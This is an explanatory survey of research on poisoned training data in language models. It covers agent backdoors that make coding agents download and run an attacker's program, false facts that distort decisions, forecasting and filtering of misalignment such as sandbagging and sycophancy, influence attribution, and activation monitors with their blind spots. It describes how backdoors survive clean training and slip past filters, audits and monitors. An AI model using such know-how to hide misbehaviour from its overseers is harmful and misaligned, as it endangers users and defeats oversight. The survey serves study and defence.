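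In *Phantom Transfer*, by contrast, the hidden preferences depended more on the poisoned share of the data than on the number of poisoned rows. The two results can both be right, because clean data counteracts a constant preference but may not counteract a backdoor.

Consider all the training examples that resemble a certain prompt. Suppose $n$ of them show the unwanted behavior and $N$ show ordinary behavior. If the model gives the unwanted behavior a probability of $q$, its average loss on these examples is

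$$L(q) = -\frac{n}{n+N}\log q - \frac{N}{n+N}\log(1-q)$$

and this is lowest when

$$q = \frac{n}{n+N}$$

When a preference has no trigger, ordinary examples are counterexamples to it, so the same number of poisoned examples has less effect in a larger dataset. With 250 poisoned examples, the best value of $q$ is 1% if there are 24,750 ordinary examples and 0.05% if there are 499,750.

A backdoor's trigger may appear only in the poisoned documents. In that case, $N$ is zero among the examples that contain the trigger, and the best value of $q$ for them is 1, no matter how much clean text without the trigger the developer adds. The model only needs enough poisoned documents to learn the connection between the trigger and the backdoor behavior.

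This argument is based on the training loss, and neither study tested it directly. It also simplifies hidden preferences, which models can learn from rows that never state them. But it suggests that adding clean data is a better defense against a constant preference than against a backdoor.

A filter can catch most poisoned documents and still leave enough to install a backdoor, so the number it misses matters as well as the percentage it catches. If a corpus contains 5,000 poisoned documents and a filter catches 90% of them, 500 remain, which is twice as many as the backdoors in Souly's experiments needed.

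Those backdoors were fairly simple, and Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, describes the behaviors as low-stakes. The number 250 may therefore not apply to more complicated or harmful backdoors.

### Backdoors that survive later training

A more serious test is whether a coding agent takes a harmful action. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then turned the models into agents that operate a computer through text commands, using three more stages of training, all on clean data: finetuning on examples, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning.

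The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. One trigger was ordinary text that might appear in a user's request, and the other was a rare string of characters. The table shows how often the backdoor worked after all three clean stages.

| Model size | Ordinary-text trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
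| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

For these figures, the researchers let the agent try each request 32 times and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. The highest figure therefore doesn't mean that the agent would run the command nine times out of ten. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure, since $1 - 0.92^{32} \approx 0.93$. The researchers argue that this is a fair measure because an attacker can wait for one success among many users.

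The clean training hardly weakened the backdoor in the largest model. With the ordinary-text trigger, it worked for 92.0% of requests after finetuning and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The poisoned agents never issued the harmful command on a standard set of ordinary command requests. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. A developer could therefore screen the finetuning corpus perfectly, test the agent's abilities and still release it with a backdoor.

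Hu and colleagues also tested smaller shares of poisoned data with the rare-string trigger. In single runs of the largest model, the success rate fell from 20.0% when 0.1% of the data was poisoned to 1.4% when 0.0005% was. Even the smallest share amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times the number in Souly's main result. A harmful command that has to persist through three more stages of training may be harder to implant than a simpler behavior. Every dataset in this study was the same size, so the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share mattered more.

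The researchers added the poison to a finished corpus, so it didn't have to be picked up by a web crawler or pass a developer's filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, developed a method called HalfLife to estimate whether content planted on the web survives crawling and data curation. They conclude that public discussion areas on other people's websites are a possible route into training data. This makes the attack more plausible, but a full test would have to follow the same documents from a website to a finished agent.

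Later training can strengthen a backdoor from finetuning data. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Zhang, 2026) tested Qwen3 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 as agents. The poisoned finetuning examples taught them to consult an outside tool that an attacker controlled. Right after finetuning, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time, so an audit at that point would probably have found nothing.

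The developer's own reinforcement learning then made the problem much worse. Because the tool returned correct answers, agents that used it earned higher rewards. The success rate rose to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on new ones, although nobody had tampered with the reinforcement learning. A developer who trains in several stages therefore needs to repeat the audit after the last one, though LLM auditors had a precision of only 4.5% in this case.

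### From a false answer to a wrong decision

An experiment can also mislead if it tests a model only on the false claim itself. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested models on decisions that depend on the claim. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country, and trained matching models on the same number of true statements.

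The researchers first compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and false capitals. On average, the models trained on false statements favored the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of these comparisons. These percentages don't measure how often the models would state the false capital in conversation, because the test considered only two possible answers.

The decision came from a game called Guess the Capital:

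1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. Each city has a code of seven binary digits.
2. For each digit, the model has to judge whether the capital is among the four cities whose code has a 1 in that position. It doesn't see the board or know that its answers feed into a decision.
3. A fixed rule picks the city whose code best matches the seven answers.

Any two codes differ in four positions, so the rule can correct one wrong answer. The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

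| Model | Picked false capital, true training | Picked false capital, false training | Picked true capital, true training | Picked true capital, false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |

False training lowered accuracy in all eight models, by 3.3 to 26.4 percentage points. The share of decisions for the false capital rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 points, and judged by that increase alone, the direct questions could reasonably seem to have exaggerated the harm. Accuracy fell further because the models also made more decisions for cities that were neither the true capital nor the false one.

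The game's rule helps explain those other errors, because it means a false fact can cause mistakes that don't look connected to it. Suppose a model answers two of the four questions that separate Paris from Berlin as if the capital were Paris, and the other two as if it were Berlin. Its answers then match both cities equally well, and may match a third city's code just as well. The game breaks the tie using the model's confidence in each answer, so it may pick the third city.

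A model could answer the direct question correctly and still make the wrong decision. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still answered with the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the false training changed a correct decision to one for the false capital. The false statements had lowered the model's confidence in the true capital without changing its answer to the direct question.

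Retraining on true statements sometimes corrected a model's answers without correcting its decisions. In one experiment, the retrained models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of comparisons but won the game only 10.8% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 88.4% for clean models given the same extra training. When the original false statements had appeared beside true ones instead of replacing them, the retrained models still won 82.7% of their games. The severe failure may therefore depend on whether the false statements replaced true ones, and that result comes from only three runs.

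The same study also included real misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had actually taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on text in which 100 passages from the false posts made up 1.76% of the tokens. They trained other copies on corrected versions of the passages or on unrelated text.

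The models trained on false posts mentioned arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 3 of 36 after corrected training and 1 of 36 after unrelated text. Most of these prompts didn't mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a test that searched for that number would have missed the other eight false accounts.

A second experiment changed the number and the wording separately. Passages that gave the correct number, 24, but used the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false claims about arrests in 58.3% of answers. Passages that gave the number 183 but used accurate wording about charges led to no such claims. A filter that checks figures against official records would let through the passages that taught the model the false story.

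A good control can also show that false training data did less harm than it seemed to. After Qwen3.5 9B trained on false capitals, its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 4.39 points. Training on true capitals lowered the score nearly as much, so most of the drop did not come from the falsehoods. The 0.31-point difference could easily have been chance.

### What has happened outside laboratories

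In all of these experiments, researchers supplied the bad data. The bushfire posts were real, but Tian and Rizoiu added them to the training data themselves and don't suggest that any deployed model learned from them. The results show what bad data can do under certain conditions, but not that attackers have used it this way.

*Trained to betray*, a Microsoft article from November (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can lead to malicious actions, including remote code execution, in which an attacker runs a program on someone else's computer. Both are part of a developer's supply chain, which is the data, models and software it takes from others. A developer who screens every row of its own data can still inherit a problem from someone else's model.

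Attackers have compromised other parts of that supply chain. Also in November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* that two releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents contained code for stealing login credentials. The releases appeared on PyPI, a public source of Python software. Screening training data wouldn't have stopped this attack, because the attackers had altered software.

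False information online has also reached users through AI products. Tian and Rizoiu recount that Amazon opened an inquiry in 2020 after its Alexa assistant gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers. Alexa had drawn on misleading websites, so the case shows a failure in choosing sources and isn't evidence of poisoned training data.

The clearest documented cases involving training data are accidents that developers reported in their own pipelines, such as the partisan answers in NVIDIA's synthetic data. These accidents were much less harmful than a backdoor.

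Deliberate poisoning would be harder to notice. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out that models with backdoors behave normally under almost all conditions. Banerjee, writing in the newsletter The Substrate, suggests that the small number of known sabotage operations may also reflect survivorship bias, because victims are reluctant to admit their systems were compromised and attackers have no reason to advertise it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that poisoning is uncommon, and developers can't use it to estimate the risk reliably.

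## Whether the effect of a dataset can be predicted or traced

A developer can measure how a dataset changes a model by finetuning a copy on it and testing the result. But that takes a training run for every candidate dataset, may create the model the developer wanted to avoid, and doesn't show which examples to remove. Researchers have therefore tried to predict the effect before training, detect it during training, and trace it to particular examples afterward.

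### Forecasting misalignment from the data

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions, each about whether finetuning a particular model on a particular dataset will make a certain kind of misbehavior noticeably more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

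Ten of the datasets each demonstrate one kind of failure in one field. In the business dataset, the assistant enthusiastically approves flawed plans, and in the coding dataset it gives shallow solutions. The researchers kept only examples that a GPT-5 safety monitor did not flag, so these datasets resemble what might get past a developer's screening. Six more contain accurate answers on subjects such as astronomy and law. The other 16 come from Dolci and UltraChat, two public finetuning corpora, and most have 10% to 50% flawed examples mixed in.

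To find the correct answers, the researchers finetuned the models and tested them before and after on 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode. In one sycophancy question, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned answer is to praise the plan. They counted a failure mode as emerging only if the increase in misaligned answers was statistically significant and larger than the same model's usual drift after training on harmless data.

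The final test used the five most capable models and nine datasets the researchers had set aside. This gave 426 cases, and the failure appeared in about 22% of them.

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher score to a random case in which the failure emerged than to a random case in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

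| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, asked about itself | 0.448 |
| 17 frontier models, prompted directly | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| An open model finetuned on earlier results | 0.682 |
| Three frontier models, shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four signals | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on the same four signals | 0.801 |

General ability didn't seem to help much. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the directly prompted models, while the newer Claude Fable 5 was right only 51.0% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes.

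### The four signals

Chen and colleagues got their best result by splitting the forecast into four numbers and letting a simple formula combine them:

- The base rate, $\alpha$, is how often this failure mode emerged in earlier finetuning runs with other models and datasets.
- The coherence score, $\gamma$, measures how consistently the data pushes a model toward this failure. GPT-5 samples 100 to 200 of the dataset's 1,000 rows and writes a short report on any bad patterns. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the rows, and gives a score from 0 to 100.
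- The spillover score, $B$, is the dataset's highest coherence score for any failure mode. It allows for emergent misalignment.
- The susceptibility score, $b$, is how often the target model chooses the misaligned option before finetuning.

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. The researchers first rescaled each signal so that 0 was its average and 1 was one standard deviation above it. With the fitted weights, the forecast is

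$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -1.97 + 0.96\alpha - 0.50\gamma + 2.40B - 0.19b$$

If every signal is average, $z$ is $-1.97$ and the forecast is 12%. If the coherence and spillover scores are both one standard deviation above average, $z$ rises to $-0.07$ and the forecast to 48%.

The negative weight on $\gamma$ is an artifact of including both $\gamma$ and $B$, which are almost perfectly correlated. It is not evidence that a stronger push toward a failure makes the failure less likely. Dropping $\gamma$ left the forecasts about as good as before.

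Reading the data improved the forecasts. In one version of the test, all four signals together reached an AUROC of 0.797, and removing both $\gamma$ and $B$ lowered it to 0.736. The base rate alone scored 0.713, better than any directly prompted model, but it gives every dataset the same forecast for a given failure mode, so it can't help a developer choose between two datasets.

Three of the forecaster's signals don't depend on which model the developer will train, and the fourth adds little. The forecaster therefore mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is in general.

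The forecaster's probabilities were fairly accurate, with a Brier score of 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for a failure that emerged and 0 for one that didn't, so lower is better. Always answering 22% would score about 0.17, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.206 even with the four signals.

The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on the balanced test set, but a developer would still see many false alarms. If it were right 70% of the time for both outcomes and failures emerged in 22% of cases, only about 40% of its warnings would be correct.

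### From a forecast to a filter

Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to clean data. In each round, their system predicts which failures a dataset will cause and explains which patterns are responsible. A classifier given that explanation reads every row and removes those that show the predicted behavior. The process stops when no failure mode's forecast is higher than it would be for harmless data.

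The first test used 1,000 labeled rows, half of them harmless, a quarter sycophantic business advice and a quarter sandbagged coding help. Without the forecast, one classifier caught only 2% of the sandbagging. A more neutral prompt raised this to 9%, and the forecast raised it to 21%, so the classifier still missed most of the sandbagged rows. It is hard to tell whether an answer is shallow on purpose.

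The next test used 1,000 rows of UltraChat that had already passed OpenAI's finetuning filter. The forecast-based filter removed 244 of them. The researchers compared models trained on the remaining rows, on all 1,000 rows, and on the rows left after removing 244 at random. The table shows how many percentage points finetuning added to the share of misaligned choices, averaged over 15 failure modes.

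| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter found harmful rows that OpenAI's filter had missed, at least for the first two models. For GPT-4.1, removing rows at random worked better, and the researchers can't explain why. The gains were also small. Elsewhere, the researchers treat a shift of about half a percentage point as too small to matter in practice, and only the improvement for Qwen3.5 4B was clearly larger than that.

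Ordinary UltraChat may contain too little misalignment for a filter to make much difference. When the researchers replaced 10% of the data with sycophantic business advice, forecast-based filtering reduced the added misalignment by 26% in Qwen3.5 4B and 59% in Nemotron.

The benefit of filtering was unclear in open conversation. The researchers used Petri to question GPT-4.1 in 1,500 conversations for each version of the ordinary UltraChat data, each up to 30 turns long. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher is more concerning, the model scored 2.82 before finetuning, 2.95 after training on all the data and 2.91 after forecast-based filtering. The last two scores were statistically indistinguishable. Filtering showed no advantage in conversations of up to 10 turns.

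One possible reason is that the forecaster was trained on multiple-choice results, which may not reflect how a model behaves when it writes its own answers. It was also trained to assess whole datasets, while a filter has to assess individual rows.

### Tracing misalignment to training examples

Training data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a behavior. The basic idea follows from the training step. If training on an example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta \nabla \ell(z)$, where $\ell(z)$ is the loss on that example, then any smooth measure of behavior $\phi$ changes by about

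$$-\eta\, \nabla\phi \cdot \nabla \ell(z)$$

Suppose $\phi$ measures how misaligned the model's answers are. An example makes the model more misaligned if training on it moves the weights in a direction that raises $\phi$, whatever its text looks like.

Influence functions refine this estimate by taking the rest of the data into account:

$$\text{influence}(z) = -\nabla\phi^\top H^{-1} \nabla \ell(z)$$

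The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, one example can't move the weights far without sharply raising the loss on the other examples, so multiplying by $H^{-1}$ shrinks that example's estimated effect there. A language model's Hessian is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it.

Paulo and colleagues used these estimates to study datasets of bad advice about careers, education and cars. They finetuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from one subject, collected its answers to 44 test questions, and estimated which examples had contributed most to the misaligned answers. They then retrained the model on different selections of the examples, with 12 runs for each.

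After training on all the bad career advice, the model gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. When it was trained on only 5% of the examples, or about 295, the rate depended heavily on which ones were used. One selection produced a rate of up to 60%, and another produced only 20%. A filter that catches 95% of the bad rows could therefore leave either a fairly weak set or one that does as much damage as the whole dataset.

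Removing examples had a smaller effect. Removing the most influential 20% lowered the rate from 45% to about 40%, while removing the least influential 20% raised it to almost 55%. Removing a random 20% barely changed it. But models trained only on examples with little influence still became misaligned.

The researchers compared influence with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful text is. When all the examples were bad, removing those that WildGuard rated most harmful made no significant difference. But when they mixed bad advice with good, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998 against 0.9171 for influence, and filtering by its ratings worked about as well as filtering by influence. A content filter may be the better tool for finding bad advice, while influence helps show which bad advice does the most damage.

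An LLM judge also had trouble ranking the bad examples with a rubric that covered wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, confidence, and how vulnerable the user was. The most influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but the correlation was only moderate, and selecting data with the rubric changed misalignment less than selecting it by influence. The researchers still don't know what makes some examples so influential.

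Influence scores also depend on the model. For car advice, most models' scores correlated with one another at 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and education advice, some of the correlations were negative. Scores from repeated runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so chance explains only part of the disagreement between models. A developer can filter data using another model's scores, but the filter will usually be weaker.

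### Scoring examples by the model's activations

Attribution with gradients is slow, and the method above requires training the misaligned model first. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, offer a faster check before training. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or sycophancy. Researchers find it by comparing average activations when the model shows the trait with those when it doesn't.

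Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe how to score a training example with such a vector. If $x$ is the request, $y$ the answer in the training data and $y'$ the answer the model would give by itself, the score is

$$\text{score} = v^\top \left[ a(x, y) - a(x, y') \right]$$

where $v$ is the persona vector and $a$ the model's activations. Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training changes little when the model already responds that way. Suppose one training answer measures 3.0 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer measures 2.8. The score is only 0.2. If another training answer measures 1.0 and the model's own answer measures −2.0, the score is 3.0. The second answer is less "evil" in itself but would push the model much further.

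Kowal and colleagues show that this score is a rough approximation of influence on the trait. They timed four methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Projection of the training answer only | 57 seconds |
| Projection minus the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
| Influence on a test answer | 1,161 seconds |
| Influence on a persona vector | 1,170 seconds |

The times for the two influence methods don't include approximating $H^{-1}$, so the real difference is larger.

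The researchers tried the methods on four datasets, each half harmless and half flawed. They scored the examples, removed the worst and retrained the model. Scoring examples by their influence on a persona vector worked best overall. The projections did well on misaligned opinions and bad medical advice, but they were much less reliable on school mathematics with mistakes in the reasoning. There, projecting the training answer alone sometimes failed completely. This may be because a wrong step in a calculation has little in common with how an evil character talks, even if training on thousands of wrong steps changes the model's behavior.

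The fastest method, the simple projection, did best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues finetuned Qwen2 7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations, roughly 2% to 3% of which is toxic. Finetuning on all of it raised the model's score on a test of conversation skills from 38 to 67, but also its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they finetuned on only the 5% of examples that the projection rated safest, the model still scored 67 for conversation and only 0.8 for "evil". All these "evil" scores are low, though, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would handle a seriously harmful corpus.

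*From Data to Behavior* (2026) describes a related method that tests a whole dataset at once. The method averages the model's internal representations of the training data, adds that average to the original model's activations while it answers test questions, and checks for unwanted behavior. This imitates some of the effect of finetuning without changing any weights.

### What preference data rewards

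Preference data needs a slightly different check, because both answers in a pair may look acceptable, and the model learns from the difference between them. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to extract features from each answer, grouped related features, and looked for groups that appeared more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones. They used those groups to predict what the model would learn to do more often.

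The predictions were tested by training Llama 3.1 8B on the preference data in Dolci, a dataset from the Olmo developers. For features in the answers across the whole dataset, the predictions explained about 90% of the variation in how much the model changed ($R^2 = 0.9$). They explained 58% for changes tied to a certain kind of prompt. These changes were harder to predict partly because many kinds of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data.

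The method found preferred answers in Dolci that complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less likely to refuse them. In one example, the earlier version refused and redirected the user, while the new version largely did what the user asked and added disclaimers. Refusals weakened in the same way in four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. The method also found rows that rewarded flattery about users' physics theories and rows that rewarded made-up web links in answers on sensitive topics.

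Finding a problem didn't always make it easy to fix. The most reliable way to restore refusals was to change the reward in training:

$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \lambda s(x, y)$$

Here $r$ is the original reward for answer $y$ to request $x$, $s$ measures how strongly the answer shows the unwanted feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A developer can raise $\lambda$ to push the model further from the feature than removing rows would. Inoculation prompting did not consistently improve refusals.

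The best fix produced a statistically significant improvement on only one of four narrower problems, invented links. When the researchers removed questionable fan fiction from the preference data, the model still became more likely to write it. They found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data from an earlier finetuning stage, and suspect that other creative writing in the preference data had strengthened the same tendency. A developer who screens only the last dataset could easily miss such a cause.

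### Watching the model during training

A developer who can't predict the effect of a dataset may be able to stop training when the model starts to change. Testing every saved version, or checkpoint, with long conversations would take too much time. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) presents a quicker check based on activations.

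They measured seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. Their method works in four steps:

1. Before finetuning, find the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to each trait.
2. Every ten training steps, run the model on 115 neutral prompts and average its activations.
3. Calculate how far that average has moved along each of the seven directions since training began.
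4. Give the seven numbers to a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers. Raise an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

The researchers must first train the random forest on finetuning runs in which they have measured misalignment directly. They fitted a separate forest for each of four models with 7 billion to 9 billion parameters, then tested the forests on three new datasets.

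Of the 468 checkpoints in the test, 217 were misaligned by the 6% threshold. The monitor missed four of those, or 1.8%, and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the others. All the false alarms came in runs that later crossed the threshold. A monitor using a single "evil" persona vector missed 3.7% of the misaligned checkpoints and raised false alarms on 25.5% of the others. One that used only the training loss missed 47.0% of the misaligned checkpoints.

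The monitor can distinguish misaligned models from those that finetuning has changed harmlessly. In another test, the researchers finetuned some copies of the models on dangerous advice about extreme sports and others on safe answers to the same questions. The safe answers also moved the activations, sometimes by more than half as much as the dangerous ones, but the monitor falsely flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of misaligned ones.

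However, it gives little advance warning. Of 24 runs that became misaligned, it flagged four before the model crossed the threshold, 16 at the same checkpoint, and four afterward. A developer could use it to decide when to stop and run a fuller test.

A monitor can become useless in a different setting. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs missed more than 21% of misaligned checkpoints from runs that trained all the weights. One fitted on the smaller models missed every misaligned checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and refitting it on runs of that model reduced the share it missed to 16.4%. It also failed on models that were misaligned before training began, and refitting didn't make it reliable on them.

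### Misalignment that ordinary tests miss

Most of these methods depend on a behavioral test to show what misalignment looks like, and the test may use the wrong prompts. Dubiński and colleagues call a model conditionally misaligned if it behaves well on ordinary prompts but badly on prompts that resemble its bad training data.

To test whether corrective training removes broad misalignment, they finetuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The correction appeared to work. After the full 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and its TruthfulQA score had recovered to about that of the original model.

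When the researchers asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and answer as a Python string, 0.41% of the answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the instruction. Most of these came from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. Corrective training had removed most of the misalignment, but the standard test understated how much remained.

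The gap was much larger when the researchers mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With the template instruction, the rate was 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

The cue for misaligned answers can be a subject as well as a format. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

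Nghiem's monitor could miss conditional misalignment because its neutral prompts might not contain the cue. Nghiem and colleagues did not test deliberately hidden backdoors. Chen's multiple-choice questions could also miss conditional misalignment. If so, a forecaster trained on them would not learn to predict it.

Developers know what is in their own data, so they can write test questions that imitate its formats and subjects. Attribution could help them choose which examples to imitate first, although none of these studies tried that. A model's activations may also help them choose questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's activations on test questions before finetuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. Their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions, so a developer can partly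 identify in advance which questions are more likely to expose a problem.

### Access, timing and cost

The methods suit different developers because they need different access to the model.

| Method | Access needed | When it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-signal forecast (Chen and colleagues) | The data, and the model's answers to test questions | Before training | Many earlier finetuning runs to fit the formula, then LLM readings of each dataset |
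| Persona-vector projection (Kowal and colleagues) | The data and the model's activations | Before training | One to two and a half minutes per 1,000 examples |
| Feature comparison (Bhalla and colleagues) | Preference data, activations and a sparse autoencoder | Before preference training | Training the autoencoder and running the model on all the data |
| Activation monitor (Nghiem and colleagues) | Activations at many checkpoints | During training | 12 labeled finetuning runs per model, then 115 prompts per check |
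| Influence functions (Paulo and colleagues) | The data, a finetuned model and its gradients | After training | About 20 minutes per 1,000 examples, plus approximating the Hessian |
| Tests that resemble the data (Dubiński and colleagues) | Some knowledge of the data, and the model's answers | After training | Writing the tests and grading the answers |

A customer who finetunes a company's closed model usually can't see its activations or gradients, so they can use only the first and last methods. The company could run the others itself.

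A developer with the weights could start with the fastest projection and save influence functions for datasets that later cause trouble. But methods that use persona vectors or trait directions require someone to name the trait first. The feature comparison can find unexpected problems, though a person has to review the results and decide which matter.

The four-signal forecast would probably fail on subliminal learning, because its coherence and spillover scores come from language models reading the rows, and Cloud and colleagues found that such readings don't reliably reveal the hidden trait. A projection might do better because it doesn't need the text to look suspicious, but a developer would have to think of checking for the particular trait, such as a preference for owls in a dataset of numbers.
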